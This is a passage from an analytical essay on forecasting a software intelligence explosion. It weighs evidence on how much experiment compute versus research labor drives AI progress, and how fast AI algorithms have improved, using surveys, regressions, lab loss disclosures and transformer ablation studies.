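Tadepalli also borrows from economic models, using a σ of 0.61 with a range from 0 to 0.83. In those simulations, learning the true value would remove only about 2% of the uncertainty about an explosion. This result gives little reason to dismiss compute bottlenecks, because σ in this model measures how well different research tasks substitute for one another, and the model doesn't include experiment compute.

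The best evidence from AI research outside Whitfill and Wu's study compares teams working at the same time. In *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022) collected data on 151 computer vision models published between 2012 and 2021. They measured how much each model improved on the baseline models its developers used. To measure each research team's quality, they trained a neural network on 49,251 machine learning papers to turn authors' track records into a single score that predicted citations and journal standing.

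Besiroglu and colleagues then compared projects within each year, so that the teams being compared had roughly the same published knowledge to build on. In the combined data for two vision tasks, 1% more compute went with 0.15% to 0.18% faster progress, and a 1% higher team score went with 0.28% to 0.30% faster progress. Across all versions of the analysis, compute accounted for 29% to 44% of the total effect. By comparison, capital equipment makes up less than 20% of research spending in most fields of American science and engineering. When they allowed σ to differ from 1, their estimates of it clustered tightly around 1 and were slightly higher for the task with more data.

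The advantages of this method are that it doesn't assume labs minimize costs and that it doesn't rely on data from a decade when compute, staff and prices all followed smooth trends. If ε at OpenAI were between 0.29 and 0.44, the labor return would be between 0.80 and 0.59, about twice Ho and Whitfill's estimate but still below 1.

But the compute in this study is what each team used to train its published model, and training a larger model usually improves accuracy even without new ideas. Part of compute's effect is therefore the benefit of scale, which doesn't count as software progress. The study gives little information about how many experiments a team needed to find its method. The team score also has no natural unit, so a score twice as high need not mean twice as much research labor, and a different scale would change both compute's share and σ. Good teams may also get more compute,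 which would make the effects of team quality and compute hard to separate.

These results make a σ near 1 a reasonable working assumption. However, Besiroglu and colleagues' data cover teams with different mixes of people and chips, and don't include anything close to a millionfold increase in labor. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the estimates from the four labs inconclusive and say it is unclear whether research needs more experiment compute as training runs grow.

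One proposal is for labs to give teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and experiment compute, using AI labor to keep the cost down. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill likewise argue that experiments are the best way to get better evidence. If λ is 1 and the two inputs start with equal weight, ten times as much labor on the same compute would make a team about 4.6 times as fast when σ is 2.58, and no faster when σ is zero. A fairly small trial could distinguish these two cases. Distinguishing a σ of 0.83 from a σ of 1 would be much harder with a trial that size, because the speedups are close together.

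## What AI researchers say less compute would do to progress

Until labs run trials like these, the most direct way to estimate ε is to ask researchers how much slower they would work with less compute. Several forecasts of an intelligence explosion rely on answers from very few people.

The figures that Forethought and others have reused come from *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. *Takeoff Forecast* cites two informal polls. In the first, on Slack, six AI safety researchers estimated how much slower their own research would go "if you had access to 10% as much compute as you do now". The median answer was 0.6 times their current speed, and answers ranged from 0.2 times to no slowdown.

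The six also estimated the effect of having ten times as much compute, and their median answer was only 1.18 times their current speed. In the second poll, on Twitter, 185 people answered the question about ten times more compute, and their median was between 1.2 and 2 times, towards the high end of that range.

### Where 0.22 and 0.43 come from

Suppose the pace of progress is proportional to compute raised to some exponent. According to the first poll, progress would be 0.6 times as fast with a tenth of the compute, so the exponent is log(1/0.6) / log(10), or 0.22. This exponent equals ε if λ is 1.

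Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, derived an exponent of 0.43 from the same source. The gap is mostly due to an adjustment by Kokotajlo and Lifland. They suspected that the Slack respondents did less compute-intensive work than the Twitter respondents, who might themselves need less compute than researchers at frontier labs. So they guessed that a frontier researcher with a tenth of the compute would work at 0.4 times the current speed rather than 0.6, which raises the exponent from 0.22 to 0.40.

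The rest comes from how they used the guess. They imagined a lab where everyone works 30 times faster on the same chips, so that each person has a thirtieth of the compute per hour of thought. They estimated that this would cut progress per hour of thought to 22% of its current rate, slightly worse than the 26% that an exponent of 0.40 implies. Multiplying 30 by 0.22 gives 6.6, which they rounded up to a sevenfold speedup. Greenblatt's figure fits this last number. Seven is 30^0.57, so thinking speed has an exponent of 0.57 and compute has the remaining 0.43. (The two sum to 1 because a lab whose people and chips all ran 30 times faster would simply make progress 30 times faster.)

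The 0.22 figure comes from six people's answers, whereas 0.43 is mostly based on two forecasters' guesses about other people. The two are easy to confuse because "40% slower" and "40% as fast" sound alike. Forethought reports that researchers expected to be 40% slower, which matches the poll, but cites this as the basis for a 21-fold speedup of software progress from full automation. Kokotajlo and Lifland's calculation reaches 21 only by assuming that researchers would be 40% as fast. With the poll's median and a constant exponent, it would give about 42. Kokotajlo and Lifland also attribute the 40% to the survey in their summary table.

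The adjustment seems reasonable to me as a guess about direction, but nothing in the polls determines its size.

 

### Greenblatt's own estimates

Greenblatt prefers an exponent of 0.5 on compute. With the same human researchers and a fifth of the compute, progress would be about 2.2 times slower (5^0.5), which Greenblatt rounds to two. In another online discussion, Greenblatt guessed that researchers working on AI capabilities would be about 2.5 times slower with a tenth of the compute, once they had adapted. That implies an exponent of 0.40, while a threefold slowdown would imply 0.48.

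The same fivefold cut would slow a fully automated lab more, because the lab would also lose AI researchers. Greenblatt assumes that having ten times as many researchers helps much less than having researchers who think ten times as fast, and so halves the exponent on labor to 0.25 for the number of researchers. Losing four fifths of both experiments and researchers would then make progress 5^0.75, or 3.3, times slower. Greenblatt rounds this up to 3.5, partly because experiments might matter more once labor is abundant.

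### What people at AI companies expect

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* reports interviews with researchers about the opposite case, in which AI supplies abundant research labor. They thought progress would still have to wait for experiments to run, but that AI could learn more from limited compute, for much the same reasons Eth and Davidson give.

Kokotajlo and Lifland describe the scenario as 30 AI copies of each employee, all working 30 times as fast, while compute keeps growing at its recent rate. The five interviewees, all current or former employees of frontier companies, estimated that overall AI progress would be about five times as fast as it is now (the geometric mean of their answers). Since roughly half of recent progress came from software, forecasters double this to get a tenfold speedup in software progress. With Greenblatt's discount for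 the number of researchers, this implies a compute exponent of 0.55.

The answer depended heavily on how the interviewer asked. When the same people estimated each source of speedup separately, such as fewer bugs or better priorities, their answers gave a combined average speedup of 14 times rather than five, which would put the compute exponent at 0.35.

Researchers also believe that talent matters a lot when compute is fixed. Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight current or former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher rather than its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times. This doesn't translate into a lower ε, because it concerns better researchers rather than more of them. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.25, a company would need about 1,500 times as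 many median researchers for the same gain. If the eight are right, an estimate based on headcounts could miss much of what very capable AI researchers would add.

In a broader survey, CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, found that more AI researchers named talent than compute as important to a project's success. Researchers also gave talent higher priority for extra funding, and a lack of talent limited their choice of projects more than a lack of compute did. Such rankings can't be converted into an exponent, and most AI researchers don't work at frontier labs.

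At the other extreme, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) treats experiment compute as the only research input, partly to keep the model simple. With λ at 1, a tenfold cut in experiment compute would make progress ten times slower, twice the slowdown the most pessimistic Slack respondent expected.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the successor to the AI 2027 forecasts, takes a middle position. The earlier timelines model counted only labor as an input to software progress, and adding experiment compute delayed the median date for a superhuman AI coder by about a year. The developers again polled AI researchers to estimate how much a tenfold cut in experiment compute would slow progress. Their model treats labor and compute as slight complements, with a σ of about 0.87. It leaves out any shift towards research that needs less compute. Lifland thinks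 such a shift might make progress faster than the model predicts.

### From one researcher to a whole lab

Each sample had five to eight people, so one or two different respondents could change any of these results substantially. The Slack answers alone correspond to exponents from 0 to 0.70.

Researchers in the poll were also estimating the effect on their own progress, whereas forecasters need to know the effect on a whole lab. A researcher who loses most of their compute can still build on results that colleagues get from large experiments. If everyone lost compute at once, those results would become scarcer too, so individual answers probably understate the effect on a lab. But a lab can limit the damage by cancelling its least valuable experiments first, and a researcher with only one project may not have that option.

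Even within a lab, the effect depends on how much labor is available to use the chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that giving the best team all of a lab's compute instead of a fifth would make that team only about 1.5 times as fast, because the chips would sit idle while people wrote code. This means the team's speed would grow as compute to the power of 0.25. With superhuman AI coders, they expect the same change to make the team about five times as fast (an exponent of 1). Estimates for today's teams may therefore not apply to a lab with vastly more labor.

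The same problem may appear in the Slack poll. Under Cobb-Douglas, the exponent should be the same whether compute rises or falls, but the median answers imply 0.07 for ten times more compute and 0.22 for ten times less. If λ is 1, a σ of about 0.63 would fit both answers. Two medians from six people are weak evidence that labor and compute are complements, and the respondents may have imagined having too little time to use the extra chips. Still, a constant exponent could greatly overstate the benefit of a 900-fold increase in labor. The AI Futures Model's estimate for an even larger increase, unlimited coding labor, is very uncertain, with a 90% range of 2-fold to 201-fold for the research speedup.

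Respondents have also spent their careers in a field where compute was growing. At the growth rate Ho and Whitfill estimate for OpenAI, the company had a tenth of its compute less than two years earlier, so its researchers can remember working with less. But back then they had fewer colleagues to share it with, easier discoveries left to make, and more chips on the way. A lab that expected its compute never to grow would probably choose different projects, such as methods that help without larger training runs. The poll also didn't specify how much time researchers would have to adapt, and the slowdown might be much worse in the first month than after two years.

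### Comparison with the spending estimate

The exponents from polls and expert guesses mostly fall between 0.2 and 0.55, below the ε of 0.67 that Ho and Whitfill inferred from OpenAI's spending. Much of the gap disappears once both sets of estimates refer to the same kind of labor.

A poll about less compute measures the effect on the pace of progress, which is λ × ε in the Jones law, while spending shares compare the value of extra compute with that of extra people. In Greenblatt's version, the exponents are 0.5 for compute and 0.25 for the number of people. Compute accounts for two thirds of their sum, so ε is 0.67, the same as the spending estimate. The next table applies this conversion to the other figures.

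| Basis of the figure | Compute exponent | ε when labor means number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Slack poll, ten times more compute | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Twitter poll, ten times more compute | 0.08–0.30 | 0.15–0.46 |
| Slack poll, ten times less compute | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Interviews, sources of speedup estimated separately | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland's guess for frontier researchers | 0.40 | 0.57 |
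| Greenblatt's calculation from their figures | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Greenblatt's own assumption | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Interviews, overall speedup | 0.55 | 0.71 |

The conversion depends on how much less adding researchers helps than making them faster. Greenblatt has also used a milder discount, which multiplies the labor exponent by 0.7 instead of 0.5. With that discount, Kokotajlo and Lifland's 0.40 converts to an ε of 0.49 rather than 0.57.

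Errors in either the Slack figure or the spending estimate could explain the remaining differences. Safety researchers probably use less compute than the average researcher at OpenAI, which would make the Slack figure too low for a frontier lab. The spending estimate may be too high if OpenAI couldn't hire as many good researchers as it wanted, or if part of its research compute went to work that respondents wouldn't count as their own experiments, such as generating training data. The higher figures in the table also aren't independent, because Greenblatt and the AI 2027 forecasters draw on some of the same polls and discuss each other's estimates.

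OpenAI's growth rates give a labor return of 1 when ε is 0.16. By the same conversion, ε would be that low only if researchers kept about 80% of their current speed after a tenfold cut in compute. The median Slack respondent expected 60%, and Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed 40% for researchers at frontier labs.

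## How fast software has improved

Every estimate of r has the growth rate of software, gA, in the numerator, so an error in gA changes r by the same percentage. Published estimates of gA differ by more than a factor of two. Ho and Whitfill's calculation for OpenAI used a gA of 1.1, which means software improved threefold a year. If it had improved tenfold a year instead, gA would be 2.3 and every value of r in that calculation would roughly double.

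Researchers can't observe gA directly, so they infer it from records of past models' performance, release dates, and training compute.

### Regressions on past models

The standard figure comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They used results for language models from 2012 to 2023 and measured performance by loss, which is lower the better a model predicts text. Loss falls in a regular way as developers add parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and training data. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues added the date to this relationship. With the symbols changed to avoid a clash with those used above, their equation is

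loss = c + a / (N × e^(mt))^x + b / (D × e^(nt))^y

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and t is the number of years since a base year. The constant c is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data. The rates m and n describe software progress. If n is 0.5, a model trained on a given amount of data performs as well as a model from the year before trained on 65% more data. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so gA is about m + n.

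The estimate was that software improved about threefold a year, or doubled roughly every eight months. After an update to the data, the 95% interval runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year. The interval is wide partly because most developers increased their compute at similar rates, which makes it hard to separate the effect of compute from the effect of the date. With OpenAI's growth rates and an ε of two thirds, this interval means the labor return could range from 0.12 to 1.2.

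The simpler method tracks the compute needed to reach one fixed level of performance, and its results depend heavily on which level researchers choose. Algorithms seem to have contributed little if the target is easy, because old models can reach it with a little more compute, but much more if the target is so hard that old models might need almost unlimited compute. Epoch AI found that this choice could change the estimate for image classification about tenfold. A regression avoids this choice but needs other assumptions. The 2024 equation assumes that software improves at a constant rate, that all labs have equally good software at any given time, and that an improvement gives the same percentage gain at every scale of training.

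### Newer and faster estimates

Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems, often become too easy within a few years or even months, so few cover a long period. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) combined many benchmarks into a single scale to compare models that never took the same tests. It then estimated how much of the growth in capability came from training compute and how much from software. According to Epoch AI's account of the work, the training compute needed to reach the same capability falls about sixfold each year. Two other methods in the study gave tenfold and 20-fold declines.

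*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, estimated that the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year from 2023 to 2025. It fitted a trend line to the models that had reached each level with the least training compute so far. A critic in the online discussion objected that the result depends mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms. Later models could therefore match those two with far less compute without being much more efficient than the best models of the time.

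Comparing individual models can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly, and used about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold improvement every month would compound to 244 million-fold in a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), a review by a contributor to the 2024 regression, treats such cases as outliers and gives a best guess of tenfold a year. It also lists a threefold estimate by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025).

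The next table gives the result of the OpenAI calculation under each estimate, with ε at two thirds. The ranges are not all comparable, because some are 95% intervals, some are 80% intervals, and the range for direct comparison spans individual estimates.

| Estimate | Software improvement per year | Range | gA | Labor return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 regression | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 | 1.1 | 0.32 |
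| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3-fold | 2 to 40 | 1.1 | 0.32 |
| *Rosetta Stone*, main method | 6-fold | 2 to 50 | 1.8 | 0.52 |
| *Rosetta Stone*, direct comparison | 10-fold | 2 to 400 | 2.3 | 0.67 |
| *Rosetta Stone*, simpler regression | 20-fold | 7 to 40 | 3.0 | 0.87 |
| MIRI, overall guess | 20-fold | 2 to 200 | 3.0 | 0.87 |
| Epoch AI's review | 10-fold | 2 to 50 | 2.3 | 0.67 |

The labor return stays below 1 in every row, but that conclusion becomes much less secure as gA rises. Tenfold progress would raise the break-even ε from 0.16 to 0.53, and several of the values inferred from polls and interviews are below 0.53.

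The growth rates of software and research inputs should also cover the same years. The 2024 regression ends in 2023, while OpenAI's staff and spending figures start in late 2022, so the newer software estimates match those figures better. The pace of progress may have changed between the two periods. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its capabilities index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared.

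These estimates mostly miss gains from post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text, because companies publish little about the compute it uses. Epoch AI's review cites an estimate that the post-training behind early reasoning models raised scores on some science and mathematics benchmarks as much as roughly ten times the training compute would have.

The feedback loop depends on the compute needed to *run* a model, for which there is even less evidence. Tadepalli relies mainly on Gundlach and colleagues, who used the prices of models with published weights to track the cost of reaching a fixed score on a set of graduate-level science questions. After they removed the part of the decline due to better hardware, the compute required fell about 3.2-fold a year, a gA of 1.17. Because this estimate comes from a few models over a short period, Tadepalli averages it with three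 estimates based on training and gets 0.92, with a range equivalent to 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold a year. In Tadepalli's simulations, uncertainty about this rate accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs.

### When better software and compute go together

The estimates have wide intervals, and they may also be wrong on average. Whitfill (2025) argues in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that some labs have better software than others in the same year, and that a lab decides how much compute to use after seeing how well its algorithms work in small experiments. A regression that leaves out differences in software between labs can therefore confuse the effect of compute with the effect of good software.

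The direction of the error depends on which labs use the most compute. If labs with better software also train larger models, their models perform better for both reasons, but the regression attributes the whole advantage to compute. This makes extra compute look more useful than it is. Researchers express software progress as the amount of compute it replaces, so their estimate of gA is then too low.

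If labs with better software use less compute, extra compute looks less useful than it is, and the estimate of gA is too high. Whitfill gives the example of a lab that only wants to release the best product. If its algorithms are good enough to do that with a modest training run, it has no reason to pay for a bigger one. The critic's account of Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3 fits this pattern, since it describes lagging developers using extra compute to catch up.

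Whitfill doesn't know which pattern is more common, but one comparison suggests that the 2024 regression greatly overstates progress. In experiments that vary the amount of data while keeping the algorithm fixed, the exponent on data (y in the equation above) is about 0.37. The regression's estimate is about 0.04. Suppose better software lowers loss by 4% a year. With an exponent of 0.04, a developer would need about 2.8 times as much data to match that improvement without better software. With an exponent of 0.37, the developer would need 12% more data. In logarithmic terms, the measured growth rate is about nine times higher with the smaller exponent.

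Dividing 1.1 by nine gives a gA of 0.12, or about 13% a year. This would reduce even the uncorrected return for OpenAI to 0.14. Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate. The derivation ignores the number of parameters and the part of the loss that can't be removed, and the exponents could differ for many reasons besides selection. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues attributed the gap to the scale of the models in their data.

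A ninefold correction also seems too large given direct comparisons of models. At 13% a year, software would have become less than twice as efficient in five years. But gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released in 2025, scores much higher than GPT-3 from 2020 on a broad test of knowledge, with about the same training compute. From this comparison, Epoch AI estimates in its review that software improved twofold to fivefold a year. A single benchmark may exaggerate the gain, because developers now choose training data partly to do well on such tests, but the exaggeration would have to be enormous for the true rate to be only 13%.

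Smaller errors are quite possible. Whitfill simulated the problem using the real dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study, with true progress set at 45% a year. The regression estimated 16.5% when software quality and dataset size had a correlation of 0.5, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. These figures depend on how much the simulation assumes software varies between labs. More data of the same kind would not remove the bias. Whitfill suggests running experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random, or finding events that changed how much compute labs used but not the quality of their algorithms.

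### Better data

If AI software had improved tenfold a year, it would have improved a millionfold over the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released at the end of 2024. The two models' designs don't look different enough to explain a gain that large. Epoch AI's review suggests that most of the gain came from better training data.

Patel and Han (2026) tested this on small models in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text. They trained models on different combinations of recipe and text, using up to 10^19 operations each, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold over the period, while better model recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, the total is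 about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. Patel and Han chose the compute themselves, so Whitfill's selection problem doesn't arise.

The 2019 text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, researchers were drawing on the whole web and training separate models to predict which pages would be most useful. The split may not apply to frontier models, which use millions of times more compute. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering helps small models most, because large ones have the capacity to learn from poor text as well. They also point out that much work on model design made larger training runs possible, a benefit that doesn't appear in small-scale tests.

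Forecasters should count the labor that goes into producing better data as an input to software progress. This doesn't change gA, which already includes gains from data. A lab's headcount leaves out the people who do this work for its suppliers. One such supplier, Surge AI, had revenue of over $1 billion by August 2025. If this labor grew faster than research staff, dividing gA by staff growth overstates the return to labor.

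Some data also takes a lot of compute to produce. Developers often train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's performance with 3% of its training compute. Counting only the second training run makes this look like a 33-fold gain in efficiency, although someone had to train the large model first. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing capabilities, but a lab can't rely on it alone to go beyond the best model it already has. Measured gA can therefore include gains that depended on compute outside the recorded training run.

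Better data may allow progress without larger training runs. In its review, Epoch AI notes that capabilities had improved over the previous year even though training compute grew little, and it thinks better data explains this more easily than algorithms that work best at large scale. Patel and Han cite Ryan Greenblatt's observation that automated researchers could find many data improvements by training models on different data and comparing the results. Those experiments would still take compute. Filtering the same web pages can also only help so much, so progress could slow unless synthetic data works well.

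Algorithms that help more at larger scales may also matter less than they seem to, depending on how often progress is measured. Davidson (2026) argues in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that AI companies probably measure it every few months. Training runs grow little in that time, so little of the measured gain comes from scale. In a regression over a decade of growing training runs, scale can account for more of the measured gain.

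### What the labs have disclosed

Outsiders usually have to guess how much compute a company used to train a model. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released some of their records. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured before post-training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that this loss fell about seven times faster after February 2026 than in the preceding years. Larger training runs also reduce loss, so gA did not necessarily rise sevenfold.

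Loss before post-training also misses some of the most important software progress. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its first reasoning model, o1, have almost the same loss, but o1 scores 142.5 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch AI capability index and GPT-4o scores 127. These figures appear in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (Synced).

Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss record in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, the company's response to Pachocki, and wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that amount in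 a single run.

Outside estimates had often been higher. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), an online discussion of the disclosure, Vladimir Nesov cut an earlier guess about the number of chips behind Anthropic's Opus 4 models from 50,000 to about 25,000. If analysts overestimated a 2026 model's compute by the same factor of two but had the right figure for a 2024 model, they would underestimate gA by about 0.35 a year.

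Kaplan also described compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since labs need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. This is compatible with the claim that better software contributed more than growing training compute to the growth of capabilities, because labs also need compute to develop better software.

If a lab keeps its training runs at 10^26 operations for a year while its software improves tenfold, software accounts for all of the growth in capability. But if the lab's staff and experiment compute grew at OpenAI's rates and ε is two thirds, experiment compute supplied three quarters of the growth in the research effort behind that software. A lab that holds its training runs steady while its total compute grows has more compute left for experiments. Treating Kaplan's first claim as evidence that researchers drive progress is therefore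 the same mistake as leaving experiment compute out of r in a forecast.

The same issue affects recent estimates of how much AI has sped up research. METR estimated that Anthropic's research had accelerated over the past year and that AI was responsible for 80% of the acceleration. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) replies that when AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a strong incentive to give them more compute. Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's formula, in which progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, to show that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half if research compute grew in proportion to the boost from AI.

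## Experiments and records on individual innovations

Trend estimates give one rate for all software progress. Researchers can also test a model's innovations individually, or look up how much compute it took to discover each one. This evidence shows more directly which gains depended on compute.

### Taking a transformer apart

The 2024 regression implied that language-model software became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the innovations behind this gain. They trained a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach the same loss.

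| Newer component | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|
| Normalizing signals before each step of a layer instead of after it | 1.87 times |
| AdamW, a method for adjusting parameters, instead of simple gradient descent | 1.67 times |
| Rotary encoding of word order instead of the 2017 method | 1.44 times |
| SwiGLU, a newer activation function | 1.17 times |
| Newer schedules for the size of training steps | less than 1.05 times |

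These gains don't multiply when the changes are combined. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed four of the changes together, they found a 1.33-fold difference, much less than the 3.55-fold they expected from the individual results. The parts of each design work well together, so an old part does more harm in a new model than it did in the old model.

At this small scale, the whole step from an LSTM to a modern transformer gave a 7.9-fold gain. For innovations the experiments didn't test, published estimates are 2-fold for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word, 3-fold for better data, and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into units. Multiplying these in brings the total to about 76-fold, still a small fraction of 22,000.

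To see whether larger models gained more, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million. They described each type with the curve

loss = 1.9 + k × C^(−z)

where C is training compute, k is a constant, and z measures how quickly loss falls as compute grows. The value of z was 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for one close to the 2017 original, and 0.067 for the LSTM. The two transformers improve at nearly the same rate, so later refinements give a similar percentage gain at any scale. LSTMs improve more slowly. To match a modern transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39. Each tenfold increase in training compute therefore multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 2.4.

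The other change that matters more at scale is in how developers split compute between a larger model and more data. Under a 2020 recipe by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, a developer with ten times the compute would train a model 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as much data. In 2022, DeepMind showed with a model called Chinchilla that a model about 2.8 times as large trained on 3.5 times as much data gives better results. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, switching to the newer recipe reduces the compute needed by a factor of only 1.2 at 10^20 operations, but by 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 and 46 at 10^25.

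At the compute of leading models in 2023, the switch from LSTMs to transformers gave a 352-fold gain, the new recipe 3.7-fold and everything else 2.6-fold. The combined gain is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. (The first version of the paper gave 6,930-fold.) The first two changes, whose gains depend on scale, account for 88% of the total in logarithmic terms. *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, a summary of the first version, gives their share as 91% for leading models in 2025. For models trained with only 10^16 operations, algorithms improved about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain Moore's law would give in a decade.

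### How an old discovery can look like new progress

Suppose a new architecture needs a tenth as much compute as the old one at 10^20 operations, and its advantage doubles whenever training compute grows tenfold. Suppose also that everyone adopts it immediately, nobody discovers anything afterwards, and the largest training run grows tenfold each year.

| Year | Training compute | Compute the old architecture would need | Measured efficiency gain |
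|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^20 | 10^21 | 10-fold |
| 1 | 10^21 | 2 × 10^22 | 20-fold |
| 2 | 10^22 | 4 × 10^23 | 40-fold |
| 3 | 10^23 | 8 × 10^24 | 80-fold |

Measured against the old architecture, software doubles every year, a growth rate (gA) of 0.69. If the number of researchers grew 1.8-fold a year, a growth rate of about 0.6, a forecaster would divide 0.69 by 0.6 and get an uncorrected return of 1.16. That is above the threshold for an explosion, although the researchers found nothing after year 0. If training compute had stayed at 10^20, measured progress would have stopped. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) uses a similar example to argue that the rapid progress in the 2024 regression is mostly an artifact of its method.

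The compute elasticity ε doesn't correct this error, because it measures how much experiment compute helps researchers find algorithms. In this example, training compute instead makes a known algorithm more valuable. A lab could owe most of its discoveries to experiment compute without ever enlarging its training runs, and one that did no research could appear to make software progress by training an existing design at a larger scale.

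Forecasters therefore need to correct gA as well as research effort. Epoch AI notes that existing models of a software explosion include either research labor alone or both labor and experiment compute. It knows of none that explicitly treats growing training compute as a source of software progress.

Forethought uses figures from the first version of the paper to show how much this could matter. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency rose 21,400-fold for models at the compute frontier, doubling about every 7 months, but 155-fold for models trained with 10^18 operations, doubling about every 13 months. Using the slower rate, a gA of 0.64, would lower the labor return in Ho and Whitfill's OpenAI calculation from 0.32 to 0.18. Even at 10^18 operations, nearly all the gain came from the switch to transformers, so progress since then has been much slower than a 13-month doubling time implies.

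Gundlach and colleagues point out that a shortage of compute could also make scale-dependent algorithms harder to discover, because they may look unimpressive in small tests. Larger runs make their advantages easier to notice. Forethought suggests that if nobody had invented the transformer by 2026, even a badly built one might beat an LSTM 100-fold.

### Disputes over the extrapolation and the baseline

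Gundlach and colleagues' experiments were much smaller than frontier training runs. Epoch AI points out that the largest used about 10^18 operations, and the largest with LSTMs used under 10^17, so applying the results to models trained with 10^23 operations extends the curves by at least five orders of magnitude. Over that distance, a small error in z greatly changes the estimated gain. If the true gap in z between transformers and LSTMs is 25% larger or smaller than measured, the total gain by 2023 could be from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, even if the curves still match the measured loss at 10^16 operations. The two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain throughout this range.

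The results may understate how well LSTMs can perform. Researchers spent years learning how to train large transformers well, and few tried to do the same for LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap with transformers. Gundlach and colleagues tried two-layer LSTMs, but these performed worse than one-layer LSTMs at every size.

The choice of baseline can matter even more than the extrapolation. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers seems to improve by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but the same models have a constant twofold advantage over ordinary transformers, so their growth rate against that baseline is zero. Both comparisons are valid, but forecasters need to know how much researchers have added to existing designs, and the second comes closer to measuring that.

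This also limits how far the criticism applies to newer estimates of gA. Studies of progress from 2023 to 2025 compare models that nearly all use transformers, so the switch from LSTMs can't have inflated their results much, though later scale-dependent innovations could have. Forethought cites studies that put the advantage of mixture-of-experts models at 7-fold for 10^22 operations and 20-fold for 10^20, far above Gundlach and colleagues' twofold estimate. Both studies found that the gain grows with compute.

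It is less clear how badly the problem affects the 2024 regression. *Algorithmic progress in language models* credited the transformer with a 7.2-fold gain, only about 20% of progress in logarithmic terms, and found no clear slowdown after its release in 2017. However, the regression assumed that each innovation helps equally at every scale, so its estimate of new progress could include the transformer's growing advantage at larger scales. A commenter on Byrnes's post replied that the dataset includes many models trained after 2018 with different amounts of compute. If later models were no better than earlier ones trained with the same compute, the regression should have found no progress. That is true in principle, but compute and release dates rose together so closely that the data barely separate their effects.

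Another commenter objected that Gundlach and colleagues tested only six innovations, while recent models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 use many others. One of these, an optimizer called Muon, may give a twofold gain alone. A co-author replied that the paper covers only 2012 to 2023. After this discussion, Byrnes raised his guess for the total gain from improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 to about tenfold, or roughly 30% a year. This guess excludes the transformer and the Chinchilla correction.

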